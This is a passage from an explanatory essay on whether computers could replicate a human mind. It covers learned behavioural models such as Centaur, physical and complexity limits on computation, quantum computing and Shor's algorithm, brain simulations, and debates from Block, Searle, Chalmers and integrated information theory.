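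Landgrebe and Smith also object that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one history of a non-ergodic system, and so could not predict what happens in an open environment. But a person has only one history too. A simulated Maria would respond to new circumstances as the real one might, without needing to forecast them. Non-ergodicity doesn't make a process hard to simulate either. A computer that tosses coins can play Peters's gamble and lose its money as people typically would. Landgrebe and Smith reply that this simple example doesn't generalise to complex systems. But they also hold that the brain can respond well to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, an ability they call intelligence. Since they accept that the brain's dynamics would be computable if we knew them, a computer with those dynamics could respond equally well. Their argument therefore depends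 on whether people can obtain a good enough model.

### Models learned from behaviour

Turing estimated in 1950 that a program of about 10⁹ binary digits could play the imitation game well. He wrote about 1,000 digits of program a day, so sixty people would need about fifty years to write it, even if they discarded nothing. He proposed instead writing a simpler program, like a child's mind, and teaching it. He expected that the teacher would often not know what was going on inside the program.

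Large language models are programs of roughly this kind. Their developers write a training procedure, which sets billions of weights by making the model better at predicting text. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, used one to model human behaviour. They collected 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people had made 10,681,650 choices, and transcribed each experiment into ordinary language. They then added new weights to Meta's language model Llama 3.1, equal in number to 0.15% of its original 70 billion, and trained only the new weights to predict people's choices. *Nature* published the work in 2025 as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*.

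Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur assigned an average probability of about 64% to the choices these people made. Specialised models psychologists had developed for particular kinds of experiment assigned 57%, and Llama without the extra training assigned 56%. (These are geometric averages, calculated from negative log-likelihoods of 0.44, 0.56 and 0.58.) Centaur did better than the specialised models in all but one experiment.

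In that test, Centaur could see each person's earlier choices. Binz and colleagues also ran it through three kinds of experiment in which it responded to its own earlier choices, which is closer to behaving than to forecasting. In one of them, some people repeat choices that were rewarded, others plan ahead from their understanding of the game, and others mix the two. Centaur's runs showed all of these styles, so it was sampling from the range of human behaviour and not just imitating an average player.

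Centaur could also predict people's choices in some tasks that differed from those in its training data. It had trained on a game about spaceships travelling to planets in search of treasure, and it could predict choices in a version about magic carpets (60%, against 54% for a specialised model). Binz and colleagues had also deliberately kept all studies of logical reasoning out of the training data. On questions based on the American law school admission test, neither Centaur nor Llama predicted people's answers well, though Centaur gave the actual answers an average probability of about 19%, compared with 15% for Llama.

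*Centaur* presents its model as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that predicting people's choices is not in itself evidence that a model uses the same mechanisms as people. The objection is fair, but it doesn't affect the claim about behaviour, which concerns only the choices.

Building Centaur did not require a Hamiltonian or any other model of the brain. Landgrebe and Smith agree that partial models are computable, so they could call Centaur a partial model and still deny that such models will ever cover everything people do. Centaur alone can't show that they are wrong, because psychology experiments have fixed instructions and usually offer only a few options, which makes them much more orderly than ordinary life.

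Landgrebe and Smith also distrust good test scores, because a model may have seen the answers in training. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on a well-known set of programming problems after finding that several companies' models could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. But it also found flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems it audited, and some of these flaws caused correct solutions to fail, which would make scores too low. Landgrebe and Smith accept that bad tests don't show that machines lack an ability.

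They also predict that machines will fail at sequences of symbols missing from their training material. The mathematical results in the previous section are strong evidence against this. Nobody had proved those theorems before, so the models can't have been reproducing proofs from that material.

Deutsch doubted learned models for a different reason. In 2019 he wrote that developers would have to stop setting testable objectives and training programs to meet them, since a thinking program has "no specifiable functionality", meaning no fixed standard for correct output. There is no such standard for Maria's behaviour either, but to train a model to predict her, developers only need to know what she did.

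Learning one person's dispositions is harder than learning what people typically do. A complete record of Maria's life would show how she responded to the situations she met. To predict what she would do in other situations, a model has to rely on her resemblance to other people. Where she is unusual, it may be wrong in ways that no one could detect from the record.

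## What do limits of time, memory and energy change?

The original thesis ignores limits on the clerk's time and paper. Brains and computers have to work within such limits, so a program that would talk as Maria does can replicate her side of a conversation only if it fits into a machine and replies before her friend gives up waiting.

### Finitely many states

Work on black holes, mentioned earlier, suggests that a brain has only finitely many distinguishable states. In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein put a limit on their number, which depends on an object's size and energy. In the form that Borsten and Kim give, an object with energy *E* and diameter *D* has at most *N* states, where

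ln *N* ≤ π*DE*

in the same units as their limit on accelerated computing. For a mass of 1.5 kilograms in a sphere 13.4 centimetres across, roughly a human brain, this comes to about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits.

Only a black hole would reach Bekenstein's limit. Recording the arrangement and motion of every molecule in a brain at body temperature would take something like 10²⁷ bits, if we treat the brain as water. Estimates of what the brain stores are far lower. In 2015 Thomas Bartol and colleagues measured rat synapses, the junctions between neurons, and concluded that each has about 26 distinguishable strengths, which is 4.7 bits. With 10¹⁴ synapses, a human brain would then hold about 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, or 60 terabytes. Bekenstein's limit is about 5 × 10²⁷ times higher than that.

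As Borsten and Kim note, a computer with a fixed memory is only a finite automaton, however long it runs, so strictly speaking neither a laptop nor a brain is a Turing machine. Computer scientists still describe laptops as Turing machines, because the program for adding numbers stays the same when someone installs more memory. Describing a laptop state by state as a finite automaton would be hopeless anyway, since a memory of only 300 bits has more possible states than the observable universe has atoms. People can likewise extend their memory by writing things down.

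A big enough lookup table could contain everything a person ever does, so knowing that a person's lifetime behaviour is computable tells us almost nothing about it. We can still distinguish between ways of producing the same behaviour by how much time, memory and energy they need.

### Polynomial and exponential cost

Computer scientists measure the efficiency of a method by how fast the number of steps grows with the size *n* of the input. The growth is polynomial if it is no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³. It is exponential if each additional item multiplies the number of steps, as in the truth-table test, where each additional statement doubles the number of lines. The table below assumes a machine that takes a billion steps a second.

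| *n* | *n*³ steps | 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.00003 seconds | 1 second |
| 60 | 0.0002 seconds | 37 years |
| 100 | 0.001 seconds | 4 × 10¹³ years |

The last figure is about 3,000 times the age of the universe. A faster computer hardly helps when the number of steps grows as 2ⁿ. In the same time, a computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more items, whereas it could handle ten times as many if the number of steps grew as *n*³.

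Energy limits the brain in a similar way. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued in 1961 that erasing one bit releases a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second, or 2¹⁰⁴ in eighty years. If checking one line of a truth table meant erasing one bit, a perfectly efficient brain that spent its whole life on the task could check a table for about 104 statements. A machine that never erased anything could in principle avoid this limit, but nobody thinks the brain works that way.

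Whether a running time is polynomial is only a rough guide to whether it is practical. A running time of *n*¹⁰⁰ steps is polynomial and useless, while 2ⁿ steps is fine when *n* is 20. The distinction is still useful because it seldom depends on the details of the machine. To check whether a word of *n* letters reads the same backwards, a Turing machine with one tape has to move back and forth between the two ends, which takes about *n*²/2 steps. With a second tape it needs only about 3*n* steps, but both running times are polynomial.

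Many problems seem to need exponential time, but nobody has proved that they do. Solving a large Sudoku puzzle seems hard, for example, although checking a finished one is easy. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP contains those whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. Basu and Sabin (2026) report in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* that most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, but that nobody had proved it by late November 2026. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of a related conjecture about formulas built from addition and multiplication. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that computer scientists had regarded this conjecture since the 1970s as a warm-up for the P versus NP question.

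### The extended thesis and Shor's algorithm

According to the extended thesis, a Turing machine can simulate any realistic computer with at most a polynomial slowdown. The computer scientist Andrew Yao, who stated a version without coin-tossing in 2003, pointed out that if this is true, engineers would only need to improve the technology behind present designs to make future computers more efficient.

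Both versions are plainly empirical. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if the extended thesis is true, its truth follows from the laws of physics. Turing's analysis of the clerk doesn't support either version, because it shows which functions a Turing machine can compute, not how its speed compares with that of other devices. Copeland and Shagrir add that the thesis is interesting only if P and NP differ. If they were equal, an ordinary computer could quickly solve any problem whose answers it can quickly check, including the one that has given the strongest reason to doubt the extended thesis.

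That problem is factoring, which means finding the prime numbers that multiply to give a certain number. In 1994 Peter Shor found a method that a quantum computer could carry out in polynomial time. To factor 15, we choose a smaller number, say 7, and look at the remainders when its powers are divided by 15. These are 7, 4, 13, 1, and then the same four again. Half of four is two, so we take 7², which is 49. Of the numbers on either side of 49, 48 shares the factor 3 with 15, and 50 shares the factor 5.

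An ordinary computer can do all of this quickly except for finding how often the pattern repeats, which may take an enormous number of steps if the number is large. A quantum computer puts its input bits into a combination of all the powers at once and calculates the remainders. Measuring the remainders now would give only one, at random. The program instead makes the parts of the combination interfere, as waves do, so that nearly all the results that don't fit the repeat length cancel out.

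Much internet encryption relies on the difficulty of factoring. To break RSA-2048, a common system, an eavesdropper has to factor a 617-digit number. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) puts the best classical attack at about 2¹¹² operations, which would take our billion-step machine 10¹⁷ years. Estimates of the quantum computer needed have fallen quickly. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) traces them from 20 million quantum bits (qubits) working for eight hours, in a study posted in 2019, to a twentyfold reduction in qubits in May 2025. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) estimates 22,593 qubits of a special kind working for 3.14 days. The lowest estimates tend to assume hardware that is harder to make. One design with fewer than 100,000 qubits needs each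 qubit to connect to ten others and, according to *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), would take nearly a month.

Nobody has built any of these machines, and nobody has proved that ordinary computers can't factor quickly. We can also be less sure than before about which problems are hard. In Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026), American security agencies say that AI companies have disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but the agencies don't describe them. A few days earlier, Aaronson's *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) reported that an AI system had found a new quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems. Cryptographers had chosen these problems to replace factoring because they seemed hard even for quantum computers. The algorithm's running time grows only a little faster than a polynomial, but it is too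 slow to be practical on any quantum computer now in prospect.

*AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (Swayne, 2026) describes a proof that quantum computers can need exponentially fewer looks at the input than ordinary computers only if the problem has some special structure, such as the repeating remainders in factoring.

### Experiments on quantum advantage

Physicists have also tried to beat ordinary computers with the small, error-prone quantum computers they already have. In random circuit sampling, the quantum computer applies a randomly chosen series of operations to its qubits and then measures them, giving a string of 0s and 1s. Some strings are more likely than others, and the task is to produce strings with the right probabilities. The task has almost no practical use, but experimenters chose it because it seems as hard as possible for an ordinary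 computer.

Google did this with 53 qubits in 2019, and teams in China and at the company Quantinuum have since used up to 83 and 98 qubits, respectively. Hangleiter (2026), in *Has quantum advantage been achieved?*, argues that these experiments succeeded. The calculations needed to reproduce them grow exponentially, and classical computers have matched only the 2019 experiment. To his surprise, fewer than half of the researchers he asked agreed.

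One reason for doubt is noise. If each operation fails once in a thousand times, about 37% of runs of 1,000 operations are free of errors, but only 0.005% of runs of 10,000 are. The superconducting machines reached a quality of about 0.1%, where 100% would be a perfect quantum state. The extended thesis is about growth, so a machine whose error rate stays the same as the runs get longer is not a counterexample, however well it performs at one size. Hangleiter replies that engineers have reduced errors fast enough to keep the quality at about 0.1% as the machines have grown. He still counts scalability as an open loophole, along with the difficulty of checking results that no classical computer can reproduce.

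Researchers using classical computers can quickly challenge claims of quantum advantage. IBM's *Quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation* announced one such claim on 30 July 2026, after IBM and the University of Chicago ran a 70-qubit circuit with built-in error checks and collected 2,051 strings in 16.1 minutes. In August, Manabe, Gu and Pan (2026) calculated the exact probabilities of all these strings in 37.3 minutes on 256 graphics processors, as reported in *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment*. They estimated that producing strings of the same quality would take 10.6 minutes, less than the quantum computer had needed.

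They managed this because the qubits formed a line, so their program could work from one end to the other, storing only what crossed the boundary it had reached. IBM then ran a circuit with 64 qubits in a ring, which has no end to start from. Manabe and colleagues think their method could not feasibly simulate this circuit. Classical programs have also matched an earlier IBM experiment on magnetism, according to *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026).

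The extended thesis is probably false, which Borsten and Kim describe as the common view among researchers. The best reason to think so is Shor's algorithm together with the long success of quantum theory. The experiments add evidence that engineers can control large quantum systems, but as *Experimentally Testable Quantum Advantage in Shallow Circuits* (2026) says, they don't prove that every classical method must be slow. A large quantum computer with error correction that factored a 617-digit number would be far more convincing. Hangleiter says this would take a few thousand error-corrected qubits performing billions of operations, whereas the machines now under construction should have about a hundred such qubits performing up to a million operations.

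### Does the brain gain from quantum effects?

If the brain were a quantum computer, an ordinary computer might need an exponentially long time to simulate it. The bold thesis could then be true even if making a working copy of a person were impractical.

A quantum combination of states lasts only until something in the surroundings is affected by which state the system is in. This loss is called decoherence, and in a warm, wet brain every collision with a water molecule can cause it. In *Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (2000), Max Tegmark calculated how long such combinations could last. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane. A neuron that was both firing and not firing would have all these ions in two places at once, and collisions would end this within about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. Tegmark calculated about 10⁻¹³ seconds for the microtubules in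 which Penrose and Hameroff locate quantum processes. Neurons work on a scale of 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹ seconds, at least ten billion times longer.

Hameroff and two colleagues replied in 2002 that Tegmark had analysed a different arrangement from the one they proposed. They calculated that the quantum states would last 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, and suggested that ordered water and charged layers around the microtubules might protect them for longer. In 2015 the physicist Matthew Fisher suggested looking instead at the nuclei of phosphorus atoms, which interact so weakly with their surroundings that their quantum states might last much longer. Nobody has shown that neurons use either mechanism.

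Tegmark's argument is strong against the idea that neurons do quantum computing through their ordinary firing, but his figures don't apply to every molecule. Long-lived quantum states would make the brain faster only if it could also control them and use them on a problem with the right kind of structure. At present there is no good reason to think that the brain has an exponential advantage over ordinary computers.

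### Theories of mind that would take too long

Time limits also count against some theories in psychology. Suppose a theory says that people planning a party choose the best possible guest list, based on how well each pair of guests gets on. With *n* friends there are 2ⁿ possible lists. If each of the brain's 86 billion neurons checked a different list every thousandth of a second, the brain could check every list for 46 friends in about a second. It would need about two seconds for 47 friends and about 15 hours for 62.

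Iris van Rooij (2008), a cognitive scientist, argued in *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* that psychologists should accept only theories on which the mind computes functions that a brain could compute with realistic time and memory. Her standard allows some problems that take more than polynomial time. Some problems are exponential only in one feature of the input, and people may be good at them when that feature is small. Suppose a problem about *n* friends takes 2ᵏ × *n* steps, where *k* is the number of friends who dislike somebody. With 1,000 friends and *k* = 10, it takes about a million steps.

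Van Rooij argued that for many problems even finding a nearly best solution is intractable, so a theory doesn't become tractable just by assuming that people settle for a good solution instead of the best one. A theorist who thinks that people use a shortcut should therefore say what the shortcut computes, and that function has to be tractable too. This requirement seems right and is modest, but many elegant theories of rational choice and inference don't meet it as they stand.

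### Is learning human behaviour intractable?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij and five colleagues imagined an engineer who can use any learning method and collect as many error-free examples of human behaviour as she likes. She has to produce a program, below a certain size, that responds as a person might in new situations. The program only has to do slightly better than chance. They proved that no method can do this in a realistic amount of time, assuming that NP contains problems no fast algorithm can solve, even one that makes random choices.

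The proof shows that a fast learning method would also solve a problem that computer scientists had already shown to be intractable. The problem is to distinguish data that follow a short hidden rule from data that no program of similar size can predict. We could solve it by giving the data to the learning method and checking whether the program it produced beat chance. Van Rooij and colleagues concluded that building human-like intelligence by learning from examples is not feasible, and that the systems now on the market are at best "decoys".

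Michael Guerzhoy replied the same year in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*. He pointed out that the proof assumes human behaviour could follow any distribution. The theorem therefore shows that no method learns quickly from *every* possible source of examples, but not that people are one of the hard sources. Learning methods also favour certain kinds of pattern from the start, and those patterns may suit human behaviour.

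Guerzhoy's objection defeats the conclusion about AI. If the labels could follow any short rule, the proof would apply equally to telling cats from dogs in photographs, which machines learn easily. Centaur, the model of people's choices in the previous section, predicted the choices of new participants better than chance, and did the same on some new tasks. These results are evidence that human behaviour isn't the worst case, though they don't refute the theorem, which is about the worst case. To repair the argument, van Rooij and colleagues would have to say which distributions a human being could produce and prove that those are hard to learn.

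### Efficiency and the table of conversations

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) argues that time and memory matter to philosophy too. It considers an enormous table of replies that would let a machine hold a conversation. Computability does not distinguish the table from a person, because both compute the same function. But the table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, while a brain stays the same size. Aaronson thinks a program that could hold the conversation with a reasonable amount of memory and time would be a much better candidate for a thinker than the table.

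It is useful to know how the table grows with the length of a conversation, even though real conversations have a maximum length and the table therefore has a fixed size. RSA-2048 also uses numbers of a fixed size, and it is still useful to know that the computation needed to break it rises steeply with their length. It is harder to decide how much inefficiency to allow, since a program could be a thousand or even a billion times less efficient than a brain and still be far smaller than the table.

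### What brain simulations have achieved

The most literal way to copy a person would be to simulate all 10²⁶ particles in the brain, as the program described in the previous section does. Simulations of molecules usually advance in steps of about 10⁻¹⁵ seconds, so one simulated second would take about 10⁴¹ updates. A computer performing 2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, about the speed of the fastest in 2025, would need more than 10¹⁵ years for this even if each update were a single operation. The number of operations is polynomial, since it grows only in proportion to the number of particles and the simulated time, but nobody will ever run this program on anything like present computers.

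Neuroscientists therefore leave out most of the detail. If only the 10¹⁴ synapses matter and each needs an update every millisecond, the number of operations falls to 10¹⁷ per second of brain time, which the largest computers can manage. The table shows how far simulations of this general kind had got by the end of 2025.

| Simulated brain | Neurons | Synapses | Computer | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
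| Fruit fly, whole brain (2024) | over 125,000 | 50 million | a laptop is enough | not a limitation |
| Mouse, whole cortex (2025) | 9 million | 26 billion | Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer | about 32 times slower than life |
| Network the size of a human brain (2024) | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 graphics processors | 65 to 119 times slower than life |

These simulations use far more energy than brains do. Fugaku draws nearly 30 megawatts, so simulating one second of activity in the mouse cortex used about as much electricity as a British household uses in a month. If each processor in the human-sized simulation drew 300 watts, the processors together drew 4.2 megawatts, about 200,000 times the power of a human brain. The simulation also ran at least 65 times slower than the brain.

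A larger simulation also doesn't necessarily resemble its subject more closely. A team at Fudan University in Shanghai based the wiring of the human-sized network on brain scans, in which a single point covers a great many neurons. The network's activity resembled scans of a resting person, but nobody knows the actual connections between the neurons in a human brain. The fly simulation is much smaller but has a better basis, a wiring diagram that researchers made from electron microscope images. When its builders, Philip Shiu and colleagues, switched on the simulated neurons that detect sugar, the simulation correctly predicted which other neurons help the fly to start feeding. However, they gave all the neurons the same electrical properties and estimated the strength of each connection by counting synapses.

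Nobody has such a diagram for a whole human brain. In 2024 a team from Harvard and Google published one for a cubic millimetre of human cortex, and the images took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, images of a whole brain would take up about 1.7 zettabytes, over a million times as much. Images of dead tissue also don't directly show how strongly each synapse acts or how it changes with experience.

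The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* shows how much these missing measurements matter. It has 302 neurons, and biologists published their wiring diagram in 1986. Any phone has enough computing power for that many neurons. Simulations have reproduced some of the worm's movements, but by 2025 none had reproduced everything it does.

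## Does reproducing a mind's behaviour reproduce the mind?

A computer that talked and chose just as Maria does would match her behaviour. Whether it would also think or feel anything is a separate question. The original thesis can't settle it, because it covers only which output goes with which input, not the steps in between, how long they take or what physically causes them. If the bold thesis is true, a computer could also calculate a system's successive states, but it would record them as numbers, and philosophers disagree about whether that is enough for thought or feeling.

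### Same function, same algorithm, same causes

Two programs can add up the whole numbers from 1 to *n* using different algorithms. One keeps a running total, so for *n* = 4 it goes through 1, 3, 6 and 10. The other multiplies *n* by *n* + 1 and halves the result, so for *n* = 4 it gets 20 and then 10. Both compute the same function, but when *n* is a million, the first does 999,999 additions and the second does three operations, so someone timing them could tell them apart.

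Two systems can also follow the same algorithm but differ in causal organisation, that is, in which of their parts act on which. A board of lamps could play Conway's Game of Life, with each lamp wired to its eight neighbours, and a Turing machine can produce the same patterns by the same rules. All the lamps act on their neighbours directly and at the same time, whereas one square of the machine's tape affects another only when the scanner travels between them.

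The equivalence theorems of the 1930s are only about which functions can be computed. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) points out that Turing proved that the λ-calculus and his machines give the same results, not that they use the same methods. So a theory of mind has to include a claim about whether reproducing a mind requires the same methods or only the same results.

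Some of the theories below are about thinking or understanding, and others are about consciousness. Saying that Maria is conscious means that there is something it is like to be her, for example when she tastes chocolate. A machine might conceivably think without being conscious.

### Block's objection

In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine that could converse like a person by looking up stored replies, without calculating anything. He argued that it would have no more intelligence than a toaster. Any intelligence in its replies would be that of the people who wrote them.

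If Block is right, producing the right behaviour is not enough for thinking. His lookup table is too big to build, but that doesn't answer his objection, which is to a claim about what thinking is. Since a real machine that converses well on any subject can't be using such a table, good conversation can still be evidence of thinking, even if thinking is not the same thing as conversing well.

The table's replies do not depend on one another as Maria's do. If she forgets that her brother has moved to Leeds, hundreds of things she might say will change, whereas altering one entry in the table changes only one reply. Most functionalists, who think that a mind depends on how its parts are organised, can therefore agree with Block about the table.

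### When does a physical system realise a program?

A system realises a program if it has the states and causal relations that the program describes. This condition is harder to make precise than it sounds. Suppose an electronic gate has two inputs and one output, each at either 0 or 5 volts, and the output is at 5 volts only if both inputs are.

| Inputs | Output | If 5 volts means 1 | If 0 volts means 1 |
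|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V, 0 V | 0 V | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 0 V, 5 V | 0 V | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| 5 V, 0 V | 0 V | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 5 V, 5 V | 5 V | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

Suppose a logic gate outputs a high voltage only when both its inputs are high. If high voltages mean 1, the gate computes AND, and if low voltages mean 1, it computes OR. The same is true of whole circuits. Suppose a circuit adds four-digit binary numbers and drops any carry past the fourth digit when high voltages mean 1. It then adds 3 and 5 to get 8. If low voltages mean 1, the same voltages stand for 12, 10 and 7, and the circuit computes the sum plus one (12 + 10 + 1 is 23, and dropping the carry leaves 7). Nothing inside the circuit determines which function is the right one.

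If we match physical states to symbols more loosely, almost anything counts as computing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rock that warms one degree at a time in the morning sun. If we label its successive temperatures 0, 1, 0, 1, the rock seems to act as a NOT gate whose output is fed back in as its input.

Hilary Putnam generalised this trick in 1988. Suppose a program goes through the states A, B, C, A, B, C in six seconds. A rock's physical state changes slightly all the time, so the rock is in a different state in each of those seconds. If we label its first and fourth states "A", its second and fifth "B", and its third and sixth "C", the rock goes through the same sequence of states as the program. In 1992 Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar. If Putnam and Searle are right, saying that a brain realises some program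 tells us nothing about the brain, and rocks would have minds if realising the right program were enough for a mind.

Chalmers replied that Putnam had matched only a single run of the program. A program also determines what would have happened if it had started in another state or received another input. The rock doesn't meet this condition, because what follows 21 degrees depends on whether a cloud covers the sun. Chalmers saw that clever labelling can get round this condition too, at least for programs whose states have no internal parts, so he added another. If a program's state has many parts, each must correspond to a separate part of the physical system, and these physical parts must affect one another in the right way. To realise a program with ten on-off variables, a rock would need ten distinct parts that behave correctly from every possible combination of on and off. A program as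 complex as Maria's brain would have billions of parts, and no rock or wall would come close to meeting the condition.

This answers Putnam, but it does not settle which function the gate computes. The gate passes Chalmers's test both as an AND gate and as an OR gate, because it gives the right output for all four pairs of inputs whichever way we label the voltages. Chalmers can accept that it realises both, because he thinks a mind depends on causal organisation, which stays the same under either labelling.

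### Replacing a brain piece by piece

Functionalists do not think it matters what the parts of a mind are made of. *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (Fitz, 2025) states a recent version of this view, that consciousness is a "substrate-free functional property" of certain computational systems. Chalmers gave the best-known argument for such a view in the 1990s.

Suppose surgeons replace Maria's 86 billion neurons one at a time with silicon chips, each of which responds to every signal exactly as the old neuron did. Since each chip affects its neighbours as the neuron would have, Maria behaves as she always has, and at every stage she says that tomatoes look bright red.

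If Maria is not conscious at the end, her consciousness must have either vanished suddenly or faded. It is hard to believe that it vanished when the surgeons replaced one particular neuron out of billions. If it faded, then at the halfway stage tomatoes looked dull pink to her while she sincerely said and believed that they looked bright red. She would be alert and rational but wrong about nearly everything she experienced. Chalmers found this so implausible that he concluded she would be fully conscious throughout. He took the argument as evidence for a law of nature that systems with the same detailed organisation have the same experiences, not as a proof that fading is logically impossible.

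Searle had already imagined a different outcome, in which the patient notices she is going blind and wants to say so, but hears her own voice reporting that she sees a red object. Chalmers objected that nothing in her brain could produce these thoughts, since every part is still doing what it would have done if she saw normally. The objection works if signals between neurons alone produce our thoughts, but it is weaker if processes inside neurons also help to produce them.

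Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, writes in *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026) that a neuron is a living cell that exchanges chemicals and hormones with the rest of the body, and that a chip that copies only its electrical signals leaves this out. In his view, surgeons who replaced Maria's neurons with such chips would be removing the physical basis of her experience. But anyone who takes this view still has to explain what she would experience when half of that basis was gone, and why she would not notice.

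Chalmers's argument also depends on computability. A digital chip can replace a neuron only if a computer can calculate whatever the neuron does that affects other neurons, so something like the bold thesis has to be true of neurons.

Chips that replace neurons one by one keep the brain's causal organisation, whereas a program that simulates the brain on an ordinary computer sends everything through a processor. Chalmers thinks such a program could still be conscious, because each simulated neuron corresponds to voltages in the computer's memory, and these voltages affect one another through the processor in the same pattern as the neurons do.

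### Simulated storms and simulated sums

Searle granted that a computer could simulate the brain, but he denied that the simulation would think. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he wrote that nobody expects a simulated rainstorm to leave us drenched. The same paper describes what became known as the Chinese Room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People pass in notes in Chinese, and he follows the rules to work out which characters to write in return. His replies are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands none of them.

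The man in Searle's room does the same job as Turing's clerk, following written rules by hand. If any computer program can converse in Chinese, Searle could assume that a rulebook for doing so exists, because a clerk can do by hand whatever a Turing machine can. A language model with 70 billion weights does about 140 billion multiplications and additions for each word or part of a word it produces. At ten seconds per operation, the man would need about 44,000 years to produce one.

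Searle concluded that following a program can't be enough for understanding. The most common reply is that the man is only one part of the system. The man, the rulebook and his notes together may understand Chinese, just as Maria understands English although none of her neurons does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and still understand nothing. Others suggested connecting the room to a robot with a camera and limbs. Searle thought that this would change nothing, because the camera would only bring the man more symbols (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026, *From Maps to Metabolism*).

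The Chinese Room shows that someone can carry out a program without gaining the abilities it provides. Searle and the functionalists disagree about whether anything else in the room understands Chinese.

The comparison with storms has a similar weakness. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) contrast a simulated hurricane, which doesn't make anyone wet, with a simulated pocket calculator, which really does add 2 and 2. A simulation keeps the abstract steps of a process and leaves out the material. Those steps are enough for addition, but not for a hurricane, which consists of wind and water. So before we can use the comparison, we need to know whether a mind is more like a hurricane or more like addition.

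Lerchner argues that simulating a mind does not produce one, just as a computer simulating photosynthesis does not produce glucose. On his account, computation is an interpretation of what happens physically in the machine. A computer's voltages vary continuously, and a change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real physical event, but engineers have decided to count both voltages as the same symbol. Someone has to divide the voltages into 0s and 1s and decide what these stand for, and Lerchner thinks that only a being with experiences can do this. Computation would then depend on a conscious mind already existing, so it could not be what produces one. He allows that a machine could be conscious because of its physical make-up, but not because of its program.

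Lerchner is right about the labels, as the gate and the adding circuit show. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, agree but deny that everything about a computation depends on labels. Whether a high voltage opens the next gate does not depend on the convention of calling it "1". Their test for whether something is only a label is whether changing it can lead to a false prediction. Swapping the labels never does, but someone who is wrong about which part acts on which will predict the wrong result when an experimenter interferes with one of the parts.

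Bishop and Nasuto, who side with Lerchner, object that somebody still has to choose which states to distinguish and where the system ends. Ma and Kanai accept this but point out that it is true of every science. Biologists can describe the heart as a pump or as a gland, but choosing the first description does not make it pump. Ma and Kanai's argument seems the better one. It removes Lerchner's reason for thinking that computation could not produce consciousness, but it gives no reason to think that computation does, and they do not claim otherwise.

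### One function, three devices

Kanai and Ma went on to work out what a simulation would have to share with a brain. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, begin with a tiny system. It has two on-off variables, *x* and *y*, and its output is always *x*. At each step *x* takes the old value of *y*, while *y* takes the old value of *x*, reversed if the input is 1. Here are three devices that compute this function:

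- The loop consists of two switches that keep updating each other.
- The row has a fresh pair of switches for every step, and each pair sets the next.
- The table stores the correct output for every possible sequence of inputs. For twenty steps there are 1,048,576 sequences.

Nobody could distinguish these devices by their outputs. But suppose an experimenter holds *y* at 1. In the loop, *x* copies *y* at every step, so the output is 1 from then on. In the row, each step has its own *y*, so the experimenter would have to hold them all at 1 to get the same result. The table has no *y* to hold. The three devices therefore differ in causal organisation, which the experimenter can discover without deciding what any of the states mean.

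Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory holds that such differences matter a great deal. The neuroscientist's theory includes a measure, Φ (phi), of how far the parts of a system affect one another as a single whole. Under the theory, a system in which signals only travel forwards, like the row, has a Φ of zero and is not conscious, however it behaves.

Campero and colleagues describe an example that supporters of integrated information theory use, in which three networks of three on-off units each give a signal after every eighth input of 1. The networks also go through eight overall states in the same cycle. But their units are connected differently, so they differ on the theory's measures. The first network forms a single whole with many relations among its parts, the second forms a whole with fewer, and the third splits into two smaller systems. The theory's supporters also argue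 that an ordinary computer could simulate a conscious system perfectly without being conscious in the same way, because consciousness depends on how the hardware is connected.

Adrien Doerig and colleagues objected in 2019 that nobody could test integrated information theory's claim that a network without loops can't be conscious. For any network with loops, there is one without loops that gives the same responses, at least for a limited time. If the first says "I see red", so does the second. An experiment that relies on what subjects say or do therefore can't show that one is conscious and the other isn't. This is a serious problem for the theory but doesn't refute it, because the networks might still differ in a way that we can't detect from behaviour.

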